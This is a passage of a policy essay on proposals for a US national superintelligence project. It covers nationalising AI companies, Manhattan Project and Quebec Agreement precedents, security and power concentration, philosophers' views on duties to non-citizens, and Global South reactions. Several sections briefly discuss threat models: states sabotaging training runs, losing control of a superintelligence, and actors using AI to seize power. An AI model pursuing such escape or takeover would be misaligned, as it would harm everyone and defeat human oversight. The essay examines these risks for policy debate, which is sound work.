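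In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). AI companies continue to police themselves under a voluntary accord. Trump has not said what powers the force will have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Clayton repeated the race narrative when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but a coordinating body with no stated powers is not a Manhattan Project. Nobody outside government can rule out a secret project, but it would need enormous amounts of electricity, chips and scarce researchers, and people would notice their absence from the market.

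AI executives and politicians have nonetheless begun to discuss public ownership. In March 2026 Sam Altman said it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though according to Futurism he told the same audience that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take shares in the AI companies, and Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes. Trump's former adviser David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). A minority stake would give the government some of the profits but not control over what the companies build.

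### Ackerman's case for seizure

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long criticised the American security state, wants the government to take over the AI companies, but not to beat China. He set out the plan in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, November 2025), where he expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a bailout in the name of national security. He argued that if AI was so important to the nation, a few billionaires should not control it.

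Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president give national security orders priority over other customers and direct scarce resources. He admits that the act may not permit outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman would like Congress to restore that power. He also suggests "creative lawyering" and adding judges to the Supreme Court if it resists.

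By the autumn of 2026, Ackerman no longer tied nationalization to a bailout. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, and *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published days later, argues that the owners should get nothing for their companies. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so confiscation would be even harder to get past a court.

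Ackerman's 2025 article openly recommends using a pretext, something critics of AI policy rarely find. Of the industry's national security claims, he wrote, "We don't have to believe their propaganda to weaponize it against them." He saw his purpose as democratic, but he proposed to win emergency powers with an argument he did not accept. He was also relying on judges' reluctance to question a president who invokes national security, which hurt Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon.

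Others on the left disagree about whether public ownership would help. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for public ownership so that models can serve democratic values instead of profits. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed the technology to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a state that took it over would inherit that design. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects politicians to reward their friends and regulators to protect whatever already exists.

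Seizing the companies in 2026 would give their models to the administration that demanded "any lawful use" of Claude. Ackerman concedes that his plan has little political support and treats it as a goal for the left. But whoever carried it out would leave the same powers to the next president.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The builders of the atomic bomb knew what they were trying to make, and they knew from physics roughly what it required: enough uranium-235 or plutonium, brought together fast enough for a chain reaction. They did not know whether it would work until the test in New Mexico in July 1945. AGI has no comparable test, so a project director could announce success early to please a president, or keep asking for money by claiming that the next model would be the real one. The Commission's confused definition shows that Congress might not be able to tell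 which was happening.

The existence of an AGI project would also be harder to hide than that of the Manhattan Project. Germany and Japan never understood how far the Americans had got, so neither tried to stop them. The Soviet Union learned a great deal from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. An AGI project could perhaps protect its methods better than the Manhattan Project did, but it could hardly conceal its data centres, and China has known about the proposal since the Commission published it. Rivals would know that the project existed but not how close it was to success, which would give them reason to assume the worst.

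In the 1940s the government owned the bomb and the factories that made its materials, while companies ran the factories under contract. DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium plant, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, partly to avoid looking like a war profiteer. Aschenbrenner's version would leave much more in private hands. In a footnote he calls it "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors may make parts of a nuclear weapon but never possess a finished one. The Commission did not say who would own the finished AGI. If Congress paid for it and gave the companies priority for scarce equipment, but let them keep the models, the appeal to democracy would function as cover for a very large subsidy. A contract that gave the public ownership of the model weights would answer that charge well.

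Government funding is less essential to AI than it was to the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's dollars, while investors in Stargate, a private venture for AI data centres, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. Only a government could have paid for the bomb, because only a government would buy one, whereas AI companies have other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, less than half of 1% of the nearly $47 billion in annualised revenue that Fortune (2026) reported for the company the following May. A state project would have to compensate the companies for giving up their other customers, or let them keep selling models to the public while it tried to keep the underlying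 methods secret.

### What happened to Britain

Aschenbrenner's model for the inner circle of allies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact that Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed in August 1943. Each promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what share of any commercial benefits would be fair for Britain. A year later the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war until both decided to end it.

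It lasted less than two years. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not find their copy of the second agreement. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off by making it a crime to pass atomic secrets abroad. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before America used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information.

The United States ended its nuclear partnership with Britain after Britain had already given it everything useful, and resumed it after Britain had built its own weapons and had something new to offer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite that year, which frightened Washington into wanting stronger allies, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that the two countries could share weapon designs again.

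This history suggests that a secret pact between leaders gives members of a democratic coalition little assurance if the legislature has never heard of it. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved in the project, but the alliance he recommends copying was such a pact. Amodei's coalition is better in this respect because he has published its terms, though an essay doesn't bind Congress either. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to forget, but a later Congress could still override it.

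Allies are safer if they keep something the United States needs. They have more leverage than Britain had in 1943, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips. But superintelligence might help America replace both suppliers, so the allies' leverage could disappear at about the time they needed it. They could protect themselves by insisting from the start on complete copies of the models, in data centres that their own governments control. If an American government refused, it would be asking them to trust it with more than Britain did.

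### Better security, and a bigger target

Security is the strongest reason for a national project. A private company can't easily vet its staff as an intelligence agency does, restrict where they travel or defend its buildings against attack by another state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If China can steal a model as soon as it exists, an American lead and American safety precautions are worth little. But *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

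*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, finds that the overall effect of centralization on security is unclear. A single project would have fewer points of entry to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also hold everything worth stealing in one place and might provoke a greater effort to steal it. Aschenbrenner argues that no company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage without operating under military rules. He may be right, but the government could impose such rules on several companies without merging them, just as it already requires strict security at contractors that handle classified work.

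In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn of a danger besides theft. They argue that a rival would sabotage an American project before it could succeed. It could begin with spying and then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply with malicious software, or bomb the data centres. Since America could do the same to a Chinese project, they call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". Their warning is hard to dismiss as either softness towards Beijing or salesmanship, because Schmidt and Wang had both pressed for more military spending on AI, and Wang's company would have been an obvious contractor for a national project.

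Their prediction depends on China noticing in time. AI improves through many small steps, most of them inside the companies, so no single event would make it clear to Chinese planners that they had to act that month. An attack on American soil might also start the war they wanted to avoid. And the argument applies to private companies too, since a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would care about how capable the AI was, not who owned it. A state project adds a declaration of intent, the kind of signal that begins Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. China can treat a company's new model as a commercial product, but would find it harder to overlook a programme that Congress had funded to win a race.

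### Who would hold the power

Supporters can also argue that a national project is more democratic than what exists now. Nobody elected the chief executives who decide which models to release. OpenAI's governing structure was supposed to restrain its leaders, but when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on the Constitution, courts and elections, which have long controlled armed force.

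Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course, but finds the comparison with nuclear launch authority useful up to a point, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. The American president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress or the courts. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have tried to restrict it, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. The comparison also exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's case, because putting superintelligence under the nuclear chain of command would replace several unelected people with one elected person, whom voters could remove only if elections still worked.

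Her analysis also shows where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader orders its use, but an AI company's decision to release a model can cause harm months later, when some users turn it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A president's control over military use would not prevent this. Preventing it would require rules for release, testing and access, which a licensing agency could enforce without building models itself.

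Aschenbrenner also replies that the American military could already seize power, but that laws and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, stop it. Elsewhere in the series, however, he argues that robot soldiers would make that check useless in China. If so, the same would be true in the United States.

Forethought considered concentrated power the main objection to a single project. If several companies have comparable AI, each can expose what another is doing, customers can leave, and no faction gains control of everything by capturing one organisation. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance because it was separate from the government. Under a single national project, the refusal would have had to come from an employee, whom the project could replace.

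It is also reasonable to fear that, without centralisation, several companies with superintelligence could each attempt a coup, and the government would be too weak to stop them. For reasons like this, Forethought concluded only tentatively against centralising, and it recommended measures that would help whether there was one project or many. Limiting domestic use and letting courts and congressional staff inspect the systems would help in either case. These limits would need to be in place before a project began, while its leaders still needed money from Congress.

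### Whether a project would slow down

A single project could slow down more easily than competing companies can. Its director could delay a training run without losing customers to a rival or having to check whether a joint pause would break competition law. For people who fear losing control of AI, this may be the best argument for a single project.

Aschenbrenner imagines that safety tests on the next system look ambiguous and the project's leaders want to wait three months, but then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Merging the American companies would end the race among them, but deciding whether to wait would be as hard as before. The Commission's design would not end even the domestic race, since it would finance several companies and make speed the project's stated purpose.

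The original Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent, since it continued after the German threat had gone. By then the country had built whole towns for it, the army was counting on the weapon, and a new enemy was easy to find. Officials in charge of a trillion-dollar AGI programme would have as much to lose by stopping. A legislature that wanted to slow development could do so more easily with a law that binds every company, as Amodei now proposes, than by creating an agency to win a race and hoping it would hold back near the end.

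### A design based on openness

AI 2040's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, reverses nearly every feature of the Manhattan Project. It comes from a team that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and that previously wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Each country can still destroy the other's computing power if the other cheats. This threat, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected to defeat a national project, helps enforce the agreement.

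Publishing everything is meant to let governments see what everyone is building, which makes cheating easier to detect. It is also meant to keep any company or agency from gaining a private lead that might let a small group take over a country. The team doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, or to slow down voluntarily if it were.

Advocates of an American lead would object that Plan A gives China the methods that export controls and tighter security are meant to keep from it. Publication would also help smaller states and criminals, unless governments kept very close track of the world's chips. The deal has to come before publication, because a country that published its research while its rival kept racing in secret would fall behind. The team presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. It expects AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and even in its scenario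 the agreement comes only just in time.

Washington could test parts of Plan A much more cheaply than it could start a Manhattan Project, for example by offering to publish its companies' safety research and training plans if China did the same. Openness would also help allies, because a country with the published research and its own computing power would not have to rely on Washington's promise to share. Congress could cut Britain off in 1946 because the Americans held the designs and the factories.

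## What a nation's superintelligence would owe non-citizens

When Congress cut Britain off from atomic research in 1946, the British could not vote out the members responsible. Elections make a government answer to its own voters, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, but a superintelligence would affect everyone. Someone who believes a democracy should build one first still has to explain why that democracy may design or use it to favour its own citizens.

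Advocates of a democratic lead seldom argue for this second step. Their premise that democracies are accountable covers only people who can vote their governments out. Political philosophers have long debated what states owe everyone else, usually when discussing borders, trade or aid. Most assume that many states limit one another's power, and some of their conclusions change a great deal if one state no longer has to fear the others.

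### Votes for everyone affected

The most demanding answer is the all-affected principle, under which anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why states give votes by territory. People used to deal mostly with their neighbours, so it made sense to make decisions with them. Just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived in the 1850s, what happened in Japan affected almost nobody outside it, so giving a vote to everyone affected would have meant giving one to everyone in Japan. But states now wage distant wars, dump farm surpluses on foreign markets, and write laws against terrorism that apply to foreigners abroad. Goodin concludes that distant people have the same claim to a vote as neighbours when a state's decisions affect them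 as often and as deeply.

He would add a higher tier of government and give one vote to each person affected by the matters it handled. It would deal only with matters that cross borders, so Kenyans would not vote on school budgets in Ohio. Some people would have more at stake in a given decision than others, but he thinks equal votes would be fair if the tier handled enough different matters for the stakes to balance out.

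*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that advocates of global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected. For example, a new restaurant may ruin the one across the street, but few people think the older restaurant's owner should have a vote on whether the new one opens. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that if people get votes because of their interests, it is not obvious that the votes should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine several ways of weighting votes.

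These problems are serious for ordinary legislation but matter less for superintelligence, which would affect everyone, and in ways that go far beyond lost customers. Everyone would also have the same thing to lose if it killed us all, so equal votes on that risk are unusually easy to defend.

The principle would therefore forbid one country from making the decision alone, but it can't stop a country that does so anyway. Foreigners now have a rough substitute for a vote, because their governments can retaliate with tariffs, refuse to cooperate or join a rival alliance. They would lose most of that leverage if one country gained a decisive advantage in AI.

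### What a state owes the people it coerces

Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, reaches a similar conclusion from a narrower principle. He argues that democrats believe a state must justify its coercion to everyone subject to it. Border controls coerce foreigners through police dogs, detention and deportation. The state therefore owes foreigners a justification too, and its border controls are democratically legitimate only if foreigners have had a part in deciding on them or on who controls them.

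Many philosophers reply that democracy needs a people with defined boundaries, which must be free to decide its own affairs. Abizadeh answers that no people can settle its own boundaries democratically, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on them.

He also distinguishes liberal from democratic justification. A liberal asks whether a law could in principle be justified to each person as free and equal, and a democrat also asks whether the people subject to it actually took part in making it. An enlightened autocrat's laws might pass the liberal's test but would fail the democrat's. An American superintelligence that worked out what was best for Kenya and imposed it would fail the democrat's test too, even if it was right.

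*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* disputes Abizadeh's argument, holding that a state needs democratic legitimation only from people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. This would plausibly exclude a tourist who fails to get a visa and goes elsewhere, but not people living under a foreign power's permanent advantage, who could neither consent to it nor wait for it to end. Abizadeh counts both force and threats as coercion, so the military "stick" in Amodei's entente strategy would qualify even if the coalition never used it.

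Abizadeh also thinks one of the best arguments for having many states is that they guard against a world tyranny. People under a local tyrant can hope for pressure from abroad and may be able to flee. If one state dominated all the others, people would have nowhere to go. Supporters of an American lead can use this argument against a decisive Chinese advantage, but it applies to an American one too.

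### Why a state may favour its own citizens

Most people think that a government may put its own citizens first, and the British political philosopher David Miller has spent much of his career explaining why. In his view, members of a nation are committed to one another and expect the same in return, and this mutual commitment helps sustain democracy and the welfare state. The philosopher Nils Holtug objected that it would be obscene to ask two children in danger for their nationality before deciding which to save. Miller replies in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that a Swede who pulls another Swede out of the water before anyone else is recognising someone who would be expected to do the same.

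Holtug (2011), in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, describes Miller's view as setting two standards of justice. Citizens owe one another equality, but they owe foreigners only enough for a decent life. Holtug tests this with a hypothetical society that discovers vitamins that let people live to 400 and could easily share them, but refuses because foreigners already live long enough. Miller answers that such a discovery would change everyone's idea of a normal human life and so raise the minimum. In his view, if the refusal were unjust, it would be because people without the vitamins now fell below that minimum, not because of the inequality itself.

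The case is less fanciful than it was in 2011, since Amodei hopes that powerful AI will greatly improve human health. On Miller's view, the state that controlled such AI might keep some luxuries for its own citizens but would probably have to share a cure for ageing. Miller doesn't say how much a discovery must change human life before the minimum rises.

Miller (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that a state may give its citizens extra weight when deciding whom to help, but may not violate anyone's basic rights, however much its citizens would gain.

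The other limit concerns power. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, denies that justice requires countries to be equally rich, but warns that large inequalities of power lead to injustice. Powerful countries can dictate the terms of trade because they can do without a deal, and they can decline to cooperate, as the United States did by staying out of the Kyoto agreement on climate change. Miller's most hopeful prospect was for several rich states or blocs to compete on roughly equal terms and so "check one another's power" over the rest, but a decisive advantage in AI for one of them would end that competition.

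Goodin's own defence of favouring compatriots fails even more completely once one state has unchecked power. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) denies that fellow citizens are fundamentally special. Everyone has duties to everyone, but people carry out some duties better if they divide the work. A hospital assigns each patient to a doctor because patients would get worse care if every doctor spent a few minutes on each of them. Beaches appoint lifeguards because a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way. Goodin thinks the world assigns each person to a state in the same way.

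Under this "assigned responsibility," a state may press its own citizens' claims only if everyone else has a competent protector too. Goodin compares it to a trial, where a lawyer may fight hard for one side if the other side also has a lawyer. People whose state can't or won't protect them become the responsibility of all states together.

If one country had a superintelligence that no other government could resist, most of humanity would live under governments that could not protect them from it. The leading state would lose its excuse for favouring its own citizens and would acquire duties to everybody else, much as a general duty to save a drowning swimmer falls on the only person who can do it. A conqueror could abuse this argument by claiming to be the best protector available. Goodin considered a similar objection, that his theory implied poor countries should become colonies. He answered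 that this would follow only if their people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power actually looked after them.

He also points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may conscript its citizens, tax them when they live abroad, and let factories blow harmful fumes over their towns. Customary international law forbids it to let those fumes cross a border. States often break such rules, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because citizens share in the factory's benefits and foreigners may not. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence would extend to every country. A government that asked its voters to accept a 5% risk of catastrophe would be imposing the same risk on about 8 billion people who expected less benefit from the project and had no vote on it.

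### How a small preference can cause great harm

Suppose a government asks a superintelligence to assess a policy that would give 10 units of benefit to each of 340 million citizens and take 1 unit from each of 8 billion other people. The populations are roughly those of the United States and the rest of the world, but the units are invented. The citizens would gain 3.4 billion units and everyone else would lose 8 billion, so a system that counted people equally would reject the policy.

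Now suppose the system's goals give citizens extra weight, so that each unit for a citizen counts *w* times as much as a unit for a foreigner. The system then accepts the policy when 3.4*w* is greater than 8, or when *w* is above about 2.35. A larger weight would let it accept greater harm abroad for the same gain at home.

| Weight on each citizen | Highest cost it would accept per foreigner | Total harm abroad, against 3.4 billion gained |
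|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 units | 3.4 billion |
| 2.35 | 1 unit | 8 billion |
| 5 | 2.1 units | 17 billion |
| 10 | 4.3 units | 34 billion |

A weight of 2.35 is modest, since most governments, judging by their budgets, value their own citizens far more than that. The preference does limited damage today because an ordinary government can't impose a burden on 8 billion people without meeting resistance. If nobody could resist, the weight in the system's goals might be the only limit left. A powerful system would also search through a huge number of policies, and the weight would repeatedly lead it to choose ones that shifted burdens abroad.

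Miller would object that the example treats harming people and failing to help them as the same thing. If the policy cost foreigners one unit each by poisoning their water, he would forbid it whatever the weight. If the government had to choose between giving a new medicine to citizens, for 10 units each, and to foreigners, for 1 unit each, he might let it choose the citizens. The arithmetic is identical, so a system given only a weight could not distinguish the two cases. A safer design would first forbid serious harm to anyone, then allow a preference for citizens only among the remaining policies. Some cases would still be hard, such as a policy that wiped out another country's main export industry without violating anyone's basic rights.

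A total also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A loss of 8 billion units could be one unit each for everybody, which is a slight nuisance, or 100 units each for 80 million people, which might ruin them.

No government is known to be planning a system that gives non-citizens less weight, but a system could end up doing so without any debate. American law has long let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages abroad without the individual warrants it requires for Americans. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon banned mass surveillance only of Americans. A system trained to follow rules like these would learn to give less weight to people abroad.

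### Sharing gains, repelling attacks and ruling others

A state can favour its citizens by giving them a larger share of the gains from AI, protecting them from attack, or ruling other people for the citizens' benefit. Arguments for a democratic lead in AI often fail to distinguish between these.

The philosophers disagree most about sharing. Miller would allow citizens a larger share once everyone abroad had enough for a decent life. Under Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", from *Superintelligence*, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle seems to allow unequal shares as long as everybody gains, but it rules out a project meant only to enrich or strengthen one nation.

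*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a later paper by Bostrom and two colleagues, argues for sharing AI's benefits on grounds of fairness rather than generosity. If you force people to take a risk, you owe them part of any reward. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so everyone should benefit. The summary suggests that 0.00001% of a future economy's output might be enough to give every person an income of $40,000.

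The 0.00001% figure assumes that world output grows almost 30-million-fold. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $320 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world now produces. If output grew only a hundredfold, the payments would take about 3% of it, which a legislature could easily afford but would certainly debate.

Protection from attack is much easier to justify. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* argues that people's duties to protect those close to them can sometimes override the rights that soldiers violate in fighting an aggressor. But this argument concerns defence against attackers, so it doesn't justify disarming a country that might attack one day. A perfect missile shield would protect Americans but also remove China's means of resisting American demands, so even a purely defensive project would need some other restraint on the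 country that controlled it.

None of these theories allows a state to rule others for its own citizens' benefit. Miller, the strongest defender of national loyalty among these theorists, holds that anyone who values self-determination for one nation must value it for all. Yet a government that sought a decisive advantage could win support by promising to protect its citizens from a threat, and end up with enough power to rule everyone else. If it kept that power after the threat had gone, the promise of protection would have served as functional cover for domination.

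Sharing AI's benefits can also become a mild form of rule. Some of the conditions Amodei's coalition would attach to those benefits are good, and aid with conditions is very different from conquest. But a country that couldn't treat its sick without the coalition's AI would find it hard to refuse new conditions, and commentators in the Global South already worry about such dependence.

### Speaking for people under autocracy

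Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI-enabled repression. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* responds that autocracy concerns a country's internal affairs, and that Americans should instead ask whether China is aggressive towards others. But a government can be both autocratic and aggressive, and Anthropic does cite Chinese hacking abroad. The essay is more convincing when it warns that measures each side considers defensive can look to the other like preparations for attack.

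Amodei's remark also raises a question about consent. If people in China are the chief victims of Chinese AI, a plan to save them from it ought to give them some say. They can't vote out their own government or the American one, yet they would be the first to suffer from many of the things a coalition might do to stay ahead, including economic isolation, sabotage and war. Some would surely welcome foreign pressure on Beijing, while others might fear it more than they fear the Communist Party, and outsiders can't hold a free vote there to find out which view is more common.

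By Goodin's reasoning, people whose government represses them are everyone's responsibility. That gives other states a reason to help them, but it doesn't entitle any one state to make decisions for them. A country that claimed to act on their behalf could show its sincerity by offering asylum to those who fled. If it refused them entry while citing their suffering as a reason to build more powerful AI, that would be good evidence that its stated concern was cover for pursuing dominance.

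### Whether anyone could give a global mandate

Defenders of a democratic lead have a strong practical reply. An elected Congress is at least accountable to its voters, while nobody could authorise a superintelligence on humanity's behalf. The United Nations General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and delegates from autocracies speak for governments that their people never freely chose. Abizadeh himself concedes that the institutions his theory requires don't exist globally, and that even the European Union has them only in a limited form.

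A democracy has good reason not to wait for a perfect world parliament while a dangerous rival builds AGI. But the lack of a global authority doesn't give Congress the powers such an authority would have. In many parliamentary countries, a caretaker government runs essential services until the next election and avoids major new commitments. A democracy that built superintelligence in an emergency could act similarly, using it to prevent catastrophe and leaving decisions about humanity's long-term future until other countries could take part.

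Defenders also argue that democracies have treated foreigners better than autocracies have. This argument has considerable merit. Established democracies have very rarely fought one another, and after 1945 the United States helped rebuild the countries it had defeated. Its programme against HIV, begun in 2003, is credited with saving about 25 million lives.

The record is much worse where democracies ruled people who couldn't vote for them. In 1943 a famine killed two to three million people in Bengal, which Britain then governed. Ministers in London answered to British voters and were slow to send grain. India has had no famine on that scale since it became a democracy. After 1945, the United States paid to rebuild Western Europe partly to keep communism out, a motive that a country with no rivals left would lose. So the record supports preferring a democracy to an autocracy if one of them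 must dominate, but it is much weaker evidence of how a democracy would behave once it did.

### Why a promise to share is not a right

Political and business leaders often answer such worries by promising that everyone will benefit. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that executives say AI will empower everyone, while politicians in both American parties talk about winning. Both groups may be sincere, but a promise lets the giver decide how much to share, when and with whom. People who have a right to a benefit can demand it, and can turn to someone else if the giver refuses. An American pensioner whose payments stop can go to court and vote against the government. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, HIV clinics abroad closed or cut their services, and patients could only hope for an exception. The administration soon exempted life-saving treatment at its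 own discretion.

People who gain power also become less eager to share it. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, a working-class newspaper predicted that men who won the vote would help others win it. But according to Goodin, once the middle classes had the vote, they wanted to conserve the institutions they had been attacking.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 called the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" but gave nobody a definite share of the proceeds. Scott quotes a senior space official in Trump's first administration denying that outer space was a "global commons" or even a public good. To avoid similar vagueness, a treaty on superintelligence would need to specify who receives what, who can complain, and which court or group of states would decide.

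Non-citizens would be safer still if they held something the leading state could not easily take back. For example, several governments could each have a veto over changes to the system's goals, or a trust outside the country could own part of the companies. But a state with a decisive advantage could override a veto or seize a trust, and no court could stop it. Non-citizens can have secure rights only while other states are strong enough to enforce them. A democracy that wants its promises to be believed therefore has to stop pursuing a decisive advantage and accept a lead that leaves other countries able to refuse its terms.

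## How Beijing and Global South commentators answer the claim

Advocates of a democratic lead in AI say it will also benefit people in countries other than the United States and China, who make up most of the world's population. Officials and writers from some of those countries had a rare chance to respond at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first major AI summit in the Global South, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*. More than 100 countries sent representatives, according to the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia (2026).

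Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, the best-known critic at the summit, spoke as a democrat. In *President Lula's Press Statement during the State Visit to India* (Lula da Silva, 2026), he called Brazil and India the two largest democracies of the Global South, although Indonesia, which also elects its government, has more people than Brazil. He complained that a few foreign companies and governments decide how AI develops and keep most of the profits.

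### Who writes the rules

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned the summit that when few control the algorithms, "it is not innovation, but domination". The Government of Brazil's *Mission to India* (2026) uses the line as a headline. He wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules. ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab news agency, reports that he said neither China's proposed organisation for AI cooperation nor a partnership that grew out of the G7 could replace the UN.

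Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit the opposite: "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argues that rules must be local because they should suit the needs of particular people. He adds that international bodies preoccupied with risk shut developing countries out of the AI economy and make tyrannical control more likely. This is a good argument for letting Kenya decide how its hospitals use AI, but a Kenyan rule can't stop a company in California from losing control of a model.

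The summit's final declaration suited Kratsios better than Lula. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, reports that the declaration did not explicitly mention the UN or multilateralism, and called instead for cooperation among many "stakeholders", including companies. Lula signed it, reportedly with reluctance. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, thinks this approach lets large technology companies and powerful states settle matters between themselves, while the Global South supplies data and buys the products. The Indian writer Apar Gupta objected that the organisers gave technology executives the same standing as governments and kept civil society groups out of the room. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, asks in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) what the organisers meant by "welfare for all", the motto on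 hundreds of signs around the city.

One developing country hosted the summit and many signed the declaration, but critics argue that attending gave them little influence over the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems. Under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, they would have a claim to much more influence.

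### Dependence on foreign chips and models

In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026), Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI policy in Africa, gives the figures behind the worry about dependence. Only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need, and the rest rely on free or shared tools. None of the world's top supercomputers is in Africa. In the third quarter of 2025, African AI start-ups raised $14 million, or 0.03% of the $47.8 billion invested in AI companies worldwide.

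A country in this position has to rent AI from abroad. A tax office or hospital that builds its services on a foreign model must accept the supplier's prices and the rules of the supplier's government. Okolo warns that African states could become "pawns" in a contest between larger powers, but she also thinks the contest gives them opportunities, because rival suppliers must compete for their business.

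Some commentators expect the United States and China to make African countries choose between their technologies. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes recent moves by Washington and American technology companies as an attempt to force that choice. IT-Online, a South African publication, explains how this could happen without a government order. If software written for American chips won't run easily on Chinese ones, a South African company will have to pick one system, even though South Africa belongs to the BRICS group with China and its economy depends heavily on Western capital.

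Southeast Asian leaders voiced the same worry before the AI boom. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that countries in the region did not want to be forced to choose between the United States and China. Sam Altman presents them with that choice when he claims that there is "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI.

### Labour, data and the memory of empire

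Lula told the summit that a few conglomerates were taking data from citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value. He also listed the exploitation of labour among AI's dangers, according to ANI's *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026). In one well-known case, *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its systems to filter such material. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, the journalist Karen Hao objected to calling poor countries "data rich" because the term treats their people's data as a raw material for others to extract.

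In *The New Empire of AI*, Rachel Adams argues that AI extends colonial ways of thinking about morality, extraction, dependency and government, according to *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of the book's launch there. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a related argument in her 2020 article *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. She wrote that this colonialism is driven by companies rather than governments, and that they sell solutions to social problems instead of using brute force.

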